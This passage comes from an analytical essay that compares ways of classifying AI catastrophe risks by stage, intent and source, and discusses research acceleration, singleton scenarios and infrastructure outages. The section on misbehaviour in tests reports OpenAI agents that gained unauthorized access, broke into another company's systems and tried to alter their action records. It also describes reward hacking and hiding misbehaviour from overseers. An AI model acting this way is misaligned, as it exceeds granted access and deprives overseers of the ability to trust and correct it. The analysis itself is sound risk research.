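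Choosing what to work on remains harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's actual move 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) similarly reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

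Even so, automation is advancing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. In September, OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

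The most direct evidence on speed comes from METR, which studies the capabilities of AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data. Its November report, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the report, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The finding covers one company and about a year, so it is good evidence that the feedback loop has started but much weaker evidence about how far it will go.

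Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to double the rate of progress, because experiments also need computing power and researchers find the easiest ideas first. METR (2026) guessed in a July note that progress would double if researchers worked about 3.5 times faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, these guesses imply that working ten times faster would make progress only 2.7 to 3.6 times faster.

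Full automation could be different, because every improvement in AI would then also enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues describe the balance with *r*, the returns to research effort. In a simple version of the model, *r* is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling in efficiency doubles the speed of the AI workforce, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

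If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, whereas above 1 each takes less time. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. Each doubling would take 89% as long as the previous one at the low end of that range and 72% at the high end. Chan and colleagues calculate that at these values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

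The estimates of *r* rest on limited data from a period when people did the research, and the other bottlenecks may be real. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the available evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, far longer than the week that separates rivals in the 100-team estimate. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged that the gains from automation were not yet large enough to cause an explosion but were probably approaching that level.

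AI is speeding up its own development, as the young AI story requires. The evidence for the rest of the story is much weaker, because AI is doing this with its owners' help and on their computers, and competition puts more obvious pressure on the companies than on the models. Turchin and Denkenberger thought this collaborative route would be faster. It does not make the outcome safe. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full" recursive self-improvement. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in present models could compound as the models build their successors, until people lose control.

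### Misbehaviour in tests

If AIs already cooperate with their developers, the developers might not notice an AI that was only pretending to. Goertzel argues that bad goals should show before an AI can hide them. This gives some hope, even though Turchin replies that some goals are harmless on a small scale.

The recent behaviour of AI systems partly supports Goertzel. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In their main example, from 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete a cybersecurity evaluation separately. Instead, they coordinated, gained unauthorized access to the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Anthropic and AISI published reports on incidents in their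 own cybersecurity tests the same summer.

The agents' behaviour is evidence for the premise about convergent goals, because they acquired access that nobody had given them and interfered with oversight while doing an ordinary task. It is not evidence that they wanted to survive or to gain lasting power, since both actions could have helped them do well in the evaluation. Cybersecurity tests also reward breaking into things, so they may produce this behaviour more often than other work does. A better test of the young AI argument would vary the threat of replacement while keeping the task the same. If models misbehaved more when they expected their developers to replace them, that would support the claim that time pressure makes an AI dangerous.

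Investigators discovered what the agents had done, as Goertzel would predict for AIs at this level. But an AI that tries to change its own records is already trying to hide something, and Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. The period when AIs misbehave in ways that are easy to see may therefore be short. Developers could shorten it further by training models only against the misbehaviour they detect. The number of known incidents would then fall whether the models had become more honest or just better at hiding what they do.

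## Risks from mature AI and from its breakdown

Turchin and Denkenberger describe a mature AI as a singleton that is no longer threatened by its makers, governments or rival AIs. Unlike a young AI, it doesn't have to focus on survival and can use its power to pursue its final goals. A paperclip maximizer and a benevolent AI that behaved alike during takeoff would behave very differently at this stage.

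Convergent instrumental goals would still have some influence, since even a singleton has reason to stop people from building a rival. But defending its position would take only a small part of its resources. What happens to people would then depend mainly on the AI's final goals and, if people have come to rely on it, on whether it keeps working.

### Singletons that do not value people

An AI with no interest in people could still kill them. Turchin and Denkenberger describe a singleton that moves its activities into space and leaves a weaker AI behind to stop people from building another AI or space weapons. Life on Earth might at first go on much as before. Later, the singleton might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) and leave the Earth in the dark. The exhaust of its starships might expose the planet to dangerous radiation. If people tried to destroy the collectors,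 the singleton would probably sterilize the Earth, and it might do so in advance if it saw even a slight threat.

Turchin and Denkenberger suggest persuading such an AI that preserving humanity has a small positive value. How small that value can be depends on what the AI needs. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by letting that light through. But the Earth also has about half the mass of the Solar System's four rocky planets, and its geology has concentrated many elements that are otherwise rare. Asteroids are a good source of only some of them, such as gold. An AI that needed materials could therefore give up a lot by sparing the planet, and a slight preference for humanity might not be enough.

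In a better-known scenario, the AI kills people to use the atoms in their bodies. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt this because living people could be useful to an AI in many ways. It is also unlikely because eight billion people weigh only about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. The greater danger is that the AI would use what people need to live. It might cover the land with solar panels or launch sites, or release self-replicating nanobots that use the biosphere as fuel.

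Someone could also build an AI to kill everyone, and better alignment methods would not prevent this. But unless a hacker stole a leading model, their AI would have to overtake those of companies and states with far more computing power. This makes a singleton designed to be evil less likely than a dangerous one that a leading developer creates by mistake.

### Flawed benevolence

The smile maximizer measures happiness by counting smiles. While the AI is weak, the easiest way to get more smiles is to please people, so the measure seems to work. Once the AI can rearrange matter on a large scale, printing smiley faces is much easier than pleasing people.

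Some failures of benevolence come from a false belief rather than a badly chosen measure. In one of Turchin and Denkenberger's examples, an AI comes to believe in an afterlife and kills people to send them to paradise. Its goal may be good, and inspecting that goal in advance would not reveal a false belief the AI adopted later.

An AI could also go wrong by giving too much weight to tiny probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that humanity's survival will lead to suffering 10³⁰ times as bad as extinction. The expected harm of survival is then 10¹⁰ times the harm of extinction, so the AI would kill everyone to prevent something that will almost certainly never happen. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". An AI could avoid it by limiting how bad it can rate any outcome, though its makers would have to choose the limit.

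Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a way to avoid fixed commands. The AI would work out what people would want if they had more time and intelligence, and act on that. Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that there is a single answer. An AI that looked for the values all cultures share might end up with those of tribal people or even animals, including pleasure in fighting. If it moved away from shared values, it might never settle on an answer, or settle on the values of one group, such as Chinese communists.

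This objection works best against an AI that looks for the most common values. Yudkowsky's proposal is based on what people would want after reflection, and many people who enjoy violent stories would reject a violent world. It is harder to answer the objection that people might still disagree after reflection. The AI would then need a rule for settling disagreements, and people disagree about such rules too.

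### War between AIs

If several AIs took off together, it's possible that none would become a singleton. Turchin and Denkenberger expect they would either share the world peacefully or fight until one AI or a small group ruled it. They might use cyberattacks, economic pressure or open warfare, and switch between these whenever it helped one side. Open warfare would be the most dangerous for people, who could die from its side effects as people in neutral countries could in a nuclear winter.

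War is wasteful, so two rational AIs, A and B, should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning, and each side would lose a tenth of the value of what they are fighting over by going to war. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. Any deal that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both.

To reach such a deal, the AIs must roughly agree on who would win, and each must trust the other to keep its word. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a suggestion from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that AIs could show each other their source code and combine their goals into one. They reply that an AI could present fake code. The AIs could check by inspecting each other's computers, but this would also reveal military secrets.

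Two benevolent AIs might also fight. Turchin and Denkenberger imagine one AI that cares only about people and another that cares about every living thing on Earth. People would probably do well under either, so the danger would come from the war itself. In another example, a "Kantian" AI that protects people's moral autonomy faces an AI that would impose happiness on everyone.

Benevolent AIs might find it harder to divide the world than selfish ones. A selfish AI would judge a division only by how much it gets, while a benevolent AI would also care about the people on the other side of the border and might see them as victims to be rescued. Caring about people also makes an AI easier to blackmail, because an indifferent rival could threaten to kill everyone with a virus.

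A cold war between two AIs fits badly in the singleton row of the 2018 grid. There is no singleton, and neither AI can freely pursue its final goal, because each must devote its resources to defence and prepare for an attack, much as a young AI does. Turchin and Denkenberger handle this better in their text, where they discuss AI wars after young AI and before the singleton.

A separate row for several powerful AIs would solve the problem. It could also include their slow-takeoff scenario, in which AIs merge with existing states and inherit those states' borders and values. If two such AIs later agreed to merge, they would form a singleton.

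### Technical causes of breakdown

Even a singleton with good goals might break down. Turchin and Denkenberger first consider hardware faults. For example, radioactive decay could flip a single bit in the description of the AI's goal and change its behaviour. Engineers already use redundancy to protect against random faults like this. If an AI keeps three copies of its goal and follows the majority, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, the chance that at least two are faulty is about three in a trillion.

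Extra copies do not protect against a design fault, because every copy has it. An AI that rewrites its own code may add bugs each time, and it may lose control of its surroundings while it restarts. A bug left by its first programmers might have no effect until very late. Testing cannot cover every case. A system with 300 parts that can each be on or off has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

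A singleton has no competitors, so it could test each change for as long as necessary. Turchin and Denkenberger hope that it could also design a "safe mode" for recovering from most bugs. Both are reasons to expect fewer breakdowns after a takeover than during one.

Parts of the AI might also turn against each other. To test a new version of itself, an AI must create another AI with similar abilities, which might resist when the older version tries to shut it down. A large AI would also have to delegate work. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a physical agent consists of parts that can work at cross purposes. In an AI that spanned the galaxy, an order from the centre could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, too late to stop a revolt.

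Eurisko, a self-improving program from the early 1980s, is a small precedent. Turchin and Denkenberger report that one of its own self-replicating rules disabled it. They suggest that a decentralized AI, built more like the internet, might withstand bugs better but would be more likely to split into warring parts.

If a singleton halted, the infrastructure and any brain implants it controlled could stop working, and its protection against other AIs could end. Some machines might instead keep running without supervision. Military drones, for example, could start a war once the AI was no longer restraining them.

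### Goals that might stop an AI

An AI's goals might also lead it to stop doing anything useful. This could happen through reward hacking, in which an AI increases the measure of its success without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to drug addiction and argue that the risk adds up over successive rounds of self-improvement. Such an AI might ignore the outside world, or it might keep building more memory to hold a larger reward, which could be dangerous for everyone else.

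Whether an AI would choose to do this depends on which goal it uses to judge the change. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can either make 1,000 paperclips or rewrite its goal so that it gets the highest possible reward for doing nothing. If it judges the rewrite by its present goal, it refuses because the rewrite produces no paperclips. It accepts if it instead judges each future by the goal it would have by then.

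Everitt and colleagues (2016) reach the same conclusion more generally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. They find that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of the changes and judges the future by its current goal. An AI that meets this condition would not choose to hack its reward, but a bug could still change its goal.

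Philosophical problems are another threat. David Hume argued in 1739 that facts alone cannot establish what ought to happen. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI might therefore decide that its goals are arbitrary and halt, especially if its design allows it to change them. But by Hume's argument, facts cannot prove that the AI ought to halt either. An AI can also pursue a goal without justifying it, as a chess program makes moves without a proof that winning is good. Hume's argument is a bigger problem for an AI whose makers tell it to pursue only goals it can justify.

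If the universe already contains infinite happiness, adding any finite amount *n* leaves the total unchanged, since ∞ + *n* = ∞. An AI that compares totals would then have no reason to prefer any action over another, including halting, so its behaviour would depend on how its program handles ties. An AI that considered only the difference its actions made could often avoid this problem, provided that the difference was finite.

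Löb's theorem applies to an AI that relies on mathematical proof. Let Σ be a formal system at least as strong as standard arithmetic, and let Prov(*X*) mean that Σ can prove the statement *X*. The theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, is that if Σ proves Prov(*X*) → *X*, then Σ proves *X*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system therefore cannot trust itself about a statement unless it can already prove that statement.

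Suppose an AI builds a successor that will act only after proving that its action is safe. The first AI would like to conclude that the successor's actions will be safe because everything it proves is true. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem blocks this reasoning. The first AI could check every proof itself, but then it would gain little from a cleverer successor. It could also give the successor a weaker proof system that it can trust, but each generation would then need a weaker system than the last. The entry *tiling agents* on the forum LessWrong calls this inability to trust the successor's proofs the "Löbian obstacle".

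Turchin and Denkenberger list this obstacle among the problems that might make an AI halt, but an AI could instead keep its present version, or accept some risk, as people do when they trust their own future judgment. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics that avoid the obstacle, and *Formalizing the presumption of independence* suggests that it may not apply to reasoning based on estimates instead of proofs. The obstacle makes it harder for an AI to be sure that its successors will keep its goals, which is a more serious concern than halting.

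### The halting theorem

Turchin and Denkenberger also base their worry on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem, which they take to mean that we cannot predict when an algorithm will stop unless we run it. They infer that nobody can predict whether or when an AI will halt. Turing proved something narrower, that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts on that input.

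Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof:

1. Suppose an algorithm *H* could always decide correctly.
2. Use *H* to write a program *q* that takes any program *p* as its input and asks *H* whether *p* halts when it runs on its own code.
3. If *H* answers yes, *q* loops forever. If *H* answers no, *q* halts.
4. Run *q* on its own code. It halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist.

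The proof shows that every proposed *H* fails for some program, but not that there is a program whose behaviour nobody can ever predict. For example, anyone who reads a program that just repeats one instruction forever can prove that it never halts. Whether people can prove the same of a particular AI depends on how its makers built it.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general test can tell whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but that developers can build particular AIs out of parts with proven properties. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) goes further and argues that it is sometimes logically possible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is moral or contained.

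We may still be unable to prove that a real AI will keep running, particularly if it can run any program. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that such an agent inherits the halting problem from its tools, and that checking its safety remains intractable even with limits on memory and time. But the lack of a proof that an AI will keep running is not evidence that it will stop. Banks and power stations run on software that nobody has proved will keep working.

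Turing's original question is closer to the real concern than the halting problem is. Stephen Kleene discussed the halting problem in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in his 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the machines in Turing's 1936 paper were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it will go on printing digits forever. A machine that stops printing digits may still be computing.

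People who depend on an AI need it to keep doing its job, and it can fail to do so while its program is still running. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies of current AI agents, describes some that got stuck repeating the same actions and one that disabled its own email client. Conversely, an AI that halts in Turing's sense may cause no trouble if another program restarts it.

### How likely a late halt is

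Turchin and Denkenberger think a late-stage AI is unlikely to halt, which is one reason they expect AI risk to decline after one or more AIs gain global power. They do not estimate the probability. Their view is plausible because a superintelligence would be good at finding and repairing its own faults, and the philosophical arguments for halting are weak.

A singleton might last for a very long time, so even a small annual risk of a permanent halt could add up. If the risk were 0.1% every year, the chance of a permanent halt within 1,000 years would be 63%. The total stays low only if the risk falls over time. If the risk were 10% in the first century and halved in each century after that, the chance that the AI would ever permanently halt would be about 19%. A singleton that learned from its faults might reduce its risk in this way.

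### Why dependence matters more than intelligence

Melo and colleagues want developers to build AIs that always halt after a limited number of steps, because people could then check what the AIs do. Turchin and Denkenberger consider halting a possible catastrophe. Both positions make sense, because the danger of stopping an AI depends on how many people need it.

Turchin and Denkenberger write that a singleton's halt could be more dangerous the more advanced the singleton is. The harm also depends on what the system controls and whether people can manage without it. Mathematics would suffer if a superintelligence that only proved theorems halted, but millions of people could die if a simple program that controlled every city's water supply halted and nobody could operate the valves by hand.

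The harm depends on how much of an essential service is lost, how long the failure lasts and how much people have in reserve. Suppose a failure removes a fraction *d* of the supply of some necessity, and people have stored enough to last *s* days without any supply. If they keep consuming at the normal rate, the stores will last *s*/*d* days, regardless of how intelligent the AI is. With 30 days of stores, people could cope with losing a fifth of the supply for 150 days, but with a total loss for only 30.

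Intelligence does matter indirectly, because people are likely to hand over more work to a more capable AI, and it might build systems that nobody else can operate. After several generations, people might have forgotten how to do the work themselves. Dependence would therefore probably be greatest under a singleton, but it could become dangerous much earlier.

Turchin and Denkenberger's own discussion of narrow AI suggests that a breakdown could cause a collapse while AI was still narrow. They note that power generation, transport and food production used to work without computers but increasingly depend on them, so turning the computers off would leave people without food, heating and medicine. Nuclear plants and dams can also become dangerous without constant maintenance. Turchin and Denkenberger are discussing attacks by computer viruses, but an accidental failure of the same systems would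 do similar damage.

### The outages of 2024 and 2026

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crash disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries. The damage was widespread because many important organizations used the software and their computers received the same faulty file at almost the same time. It did not depend on how intelligent the software was.

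A series of failures in November 2026 also had mundane causes. According to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026), Microsoft's preliminary review found that a software defect present since July had disrupted Microsoft 365 services for almost 24 hours. The defect caused trouble only when a backup procedure for Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat service, moved traffic to a gateway that also handled email and had already lost nearly 14% of its capacity. The added traffic helped bring down email, and at the worst point more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding.

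On 13 November, a telecommunications failure destabilized 17 of the 22 centres that manage US air traffic between airports. Early findings pointed to two possible sources, including a radio site where a contractor was installing a new router. The failure halted flights nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

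JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had problems within the next few days. Officials and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that an attack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA's outage. The agency attributed the outage to planned maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed urgent repairs to PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped find the flaws. If AI finds flaws faster, organizations must change their software more often, and every change can cause a failure.

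These outages are good evidence that a simple fault can do great damage when many people depend on the system. They are much weaker evidence that a breakdown could end civilization, because the main services recovered within hours or days, and the people repairing them still had food, electricity and other working computers.

Unrelated failures are also unlikely to bring down every system at once. If five independent systems each fail on 1% of days, all five will fail on the same day only once in 10 billion days on average. A collapse would need a common cause, or failures that spread from one system to the next. For example, power companies need communications networks to restore electricity, and those networks need electricity to run. AI could add a common cause if hospitals, banks and power companies all came to rely on the same few models, since one bad update could then affect them all.

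### Surviving without industry

If a failure spread that far and lasted for months, hunger would probably be the greatest danger. Turchin and Denkenberger warn that a large-scale infrastructure failure could lead to famine and the collapse of technological civilization. They cite, among other works, *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, a 2016 conference paper by Denkenberger, D. D. Cole and others.

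Whether people could do this depends on how much farms can produce without fuel, factory-made fertilizer and electricity. If farms could produce 40% of the normal amount and people had four months of food stored, the stores would cover the missing 60% for a little under seven months (4/0.6). In places with one harvest a year, people might run out before they could bring in a larger crop. They would have longer if they rationed food and ate grain meant for livestock, but they would still have to transport the food without the usual fuel and communications.

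If such measures worked, humanity could survive even a permanent halt, although the halt could still meet the 2018 definition by ending civilization. The measures would be more likely to work in the near future, while many people still know how to grow food, than after a singleton had run every farm for a century.

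## What ordering by stage shows about timing

A stage-based classification orders risks, and Turchin and Denkenberger hoped this order would help people estimate how long they have to prepare for each one. But "timing" can mean three things. Life-cycle timing is when in one system's life it becomes dangerous, such as before or after deployment. A risk's place in the growth of AI power is the development stage at which it first becomes possible. Its calendar date is the year it happens, or the year forecasters expect it to happen.

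A system's development stage, the point in its life cycle when it becomes dangerous, and the date of the harm can vary separately. Suppose a company trains a narrow AI model on faulty data in 2027, and the fault causes a power cut when customers start using the model in 2028. The model belongs to the narrow stage, it became dangerous before deployment, and the harm occurred in 2028. If all this had happened ten years later, only the date would change, and if the company had introduced the fault in an update after launch, only the life-cycle timing would change.

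Whether a system has been deployed is a different variable from the stage of AI development, because at every stage some systems are still in the laboratory while others are in use. Turchin and Denkenberger blur this distinction when they describe Yampolskiy's 2015 matrix as similar to their own but with "lower resolution", which treats "before or after deployment" as a rough version of "narrow, young or mature".

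### Timing within one system's life

Yampolskiy sorts dangerous systems by when and why they became dangerous. The cause can be a deliberate act, a mistake, something in the system's surroundings or a change the system makes to itself. The table gives one of his examples for each combination.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Software built as a weapon | Goals that do not match human values | An AI received in a signal from space | A self-improving AI that develops goals of its own |
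| After deployment | A hacker reverses the system's goal | The system misinterprets a spoken command | A cosmic ray flips a bit | An AI passes every test for years, then turns on people |

A system's row in Yampolskiy's table depends on when it became dangerous, which may be long before it harms anyone. The distinction is useful to developers, who have full control of a system before release and much less afterwards. Yampolskiy accepts that a danger can arise at both stages and that many problems fit several cells. He considers AI that people deliberately make malevolent the most dangerous kind, because its designers can include every other kind of fault.

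The division works less well for a self-improving AI, which never stops changing. Yampolskiy concedes that the difference between the two rows is "very blurry" in this case, and suggests asking instead whether the AI has passed human-level intelligence. This in effect replaces life-cycle timing with a development stage.

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the matrix for *The AI Risk Repository*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database of 1,725 risks from 74 documents. For each risk, they recorded whether people or AI cause it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Of the risks they could classify, 62% occur after deployment and 13% before. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear timing.

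Yampolskiy recorded when a system becomes dangerous, whereas Slattery and colleagues, who adapted his scheme, record when the risk occurs. The faulty model that causes a power cut after its launch would therefore move from "before" to "after". This may explain part of the large share of risks classed as after deployment. The percentages also measure how often authors list a kind of risk, not how probable it is. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems could lead people to overlook threats from development itself. They add that companies now retrain and update their models continually, so a simple before and after does not describe the process well.

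Clare's 2024 model extends the life cycle to society as a whole. As Arda (2024) summarizes it in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, misalignment arises when developers train an AI system, misuse when they deploy it, and systemic risks as it spreads through society, with competition raising the risk at every step. Arda finds the division useful but objects that it oversimplifies by treating the risks as sequential.

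The objection is sound. Someone could steal a model and misuse it before its release, and millions of people could depend on one model while its maker trains the next. If new models appear every few months, training, deployment and diffusion happen at the same time. All three can also happen while AI is still narrow, so Clare's steps cannot replace the development stages.

### One pandemic under four schemes

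Other schemes sort risks by intent or source rather than timing. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes misuse, accidents and structural risks. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, and an accident is when an AI behaves in a way nobody intended. Structural risks arise when AI changes the conditions and incentives under which people make decisions.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind use four risk areas in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*:

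- **Misuse:** a user instructs an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** an AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's wishes.
- **Mistakes:** an AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organizations or AIs, and changing one of them would not have prevented it.

In a shorter announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) call the mistakes "accidents".

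An engineered pandemic could belong almost anywhere in these schemes, depending on how it came about. The table classifies four versions of it.

| What happens | Stage and cause (2018) | Yampolskiy's matrix (2015) | Accident, misuse or structure (2019) | DeepMind's risk areas (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a commercial AI model to design a virus, then release it | Current narrow AI, human terror | After deployment, on purpose | Misuse | Misuse |
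| A badly trained model classes a dangerous virus as harmless, and it escapes from a laboratory | Current narrow AI, AI errors and bugs | Before deployment, by mistake | Accident | Mistake |
| An AI that has escaped from its makers designs and releases a virus | Hidden AI, non-aligned AI | Before or after deployment, independently | Accident | Misalignment |
| Two states race to develop defences against each other's viruses, neglect safety, and a virus escapes | Current narrow AI, many agents | No clear place | Structure | Structural risk |

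Only the 2018 scheme puts the terrorists' attack earlier than the escaped AI's. The terrorists need an AI that is good at biology, while the escaped AI must also be able to break out, hide and act on its own goals. The scheme leaves out most of the detail about how the terrorists got access to the model and whether its developer could have stopped them.

Yampolskiy's matrix shows when somebody might have noticed the danger. Tests before release could expose a badly trained model, but they could not reveal what terrorists would later do with a sound one. The matrix does not record how advanced the AI is, so a virus designed with a superintelligence would share a cell with one designed with a present-day model.

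Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme shows whose behaviour has to change: the attacker's for misuse, the engineer's for an accident, and many people's at once for a structural risk. But it puts a laboratory's faulty software in the same category as an AI that kills people deliberately, since no person intended either. Shah and colleagues separate the two by whether the AI knows it is causing harm.

Shah and colleagues' own areas have a different gap. If a government builds a model to design biological weapons, this is not misuse as they define it, because the government is the developer and its staff are not acting against the developer's wishes. It is not misalignment either, because the AI is doing what its developer wants. They say that their list is "not a categorization". They chose the areas to group risks that similar measures could reduce, and they accept that the areas overlap and leave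 things out.

The definitions of the four areas do not refer to the level of AI, but a stage boundary still determines what the areas cover. Shah and colleagues limit their paper to AI at the "exceptional" level in *Levels of AGI*, which is on a par with the top 1% of skilled adults, and leave new risks from superintelligence to later work.

Chin's scheme is the most detailed of those that ignore timing. It rates each risk on seven dimensions:

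- **Intent:** whether anyone meant to cause harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful.
- **Entity:** whether the risk comes from people, AI or both.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is involved or several.
- **Linearity:** whether the harm follows directly or through feedback and cascading failures.
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads beyond those directly involved.
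- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a knock-on effect.

None of these is a development stage or a date. Chin left both out despite citing the 2015 matrix, the 2018 grid and two other lists that include a time frame or a stage of emergence. Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, competent, human, single-agent, linear, internalized and first-order. These ratings would be the same for an attack in 2026 and one in 2060. "Internalized" is also hard to accept for a pandemic, which would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. Chin considers the level of AI again only when tracing how the harm comes about, because that chain starts with a model that has the necessary capabilities.

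### What the order adds

The order is fixed only where one development requires another. For example, a singleton's halt can only come after a singleton exists. Robot armies will not necessarily come before self-improving AI. In 2026, AI was already doing much of the work of AI research, while few homes had a robot that could do more than clean the floor.

The first risk to become possible may not be the first to happen. If an attack has been possible since 2026 but has a 0.1% chance each year, the average wait for it is 1,000 years. If a takeover becomes possible in 2035 and has a 10% chance each year after that, the average wait from 2035 is ten years. The order shows when to start watching for a risk, but people need a separate estimate of its probability to decide how much to spend on it.

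Estimating the time left also requires a rate of progress. If AI has to gain 40 points on some scale before a certain catastrophe becomes possible, and it gains 10 a year, people have four years to prepare. If the rate doubles, they have two. Such a doubling is a realistic worry, given METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

The level of AI that a catastrophe requires can also fall. Turchin calls this the declining "computational complexity" of killing everyone. As people build better tools, such as machines that write DNA, an attacker needs less intelligence to do the same damage. If the required level fell by 2 points a year while AI gained 10, the gap of 40 points would close in three years and four months instead of four years. Forecasts that consider only AI progress would therefore overestimate the time left.

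The order is less useful if the stages arrive close together. Turchin, in *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, argues that many kinds of dangerous AI cluster around human level. These include AI that helps with weapons research, AI that acts independently and AI that starts an intelligence explosion. Turchin and Denkenberger similarly conclude that most of the risks on their list could happen in less than a decade. In that case, governments would have little time to deal with biological attacks before facing escaped AIs, and would need to prepare for both at once.

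Combined with the agency axis, ordering by stage also shows how responsibility shifts. The people who use narrow AI, such as hackers, armies and companies, bear most of the responsibility for catastrophes involving it. If an AI with goals of its own turns against people, Turchin and Denkenberger blame AI safety researchers, or the organization that built the AI without enough safety research. Once a singleton rules the world, nobody else can correct it, so responsibility lies with those who acted, or failed to act, before it took power.

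Sorting risks by intent hides the deadline for acting on them. The label "misalignment" applies both to a model that its developer can still retrain and to a singleton that nobody can stop. Both call for the same kind of research, but the results would arrive in time only in the first case.

### What intent and source show better

An AI system's development stage explains little about why a particular disaster happened. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded from Uber's fatal self-driving car crash in 2018 that the car's AI needed to recognize pedestrians better. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a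 new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

Better software for recognizing pedestrians would not have solved that problem, and knowing that the car used narrow AI would not have revealed it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that people who think only of accidents and misuse look at the last step before the harm and so miss earlier chances to prevent it. They compare a structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

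Competitive pressures operate at every stage. They can lead a carmaker to disable a brake, a state to deploy untested drones, and an AI company to let a model improve its successor before anyone has checked it. A classification by stage puts these cases in several rows, although they share a cause. The "many agents" column of the 2018 grid groups some of them together, which is a good reason to keep the second axis.

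Classifications by intent or source also depend less on accurate forecasts. A developer can keep a dangerous model away from terrorists without knowing whether self-improving AI is two or twenty years away. Anyone who uses the order of stages to decide what to postpone has to trust the forecast much more.

### Whether risk peaks with young AI

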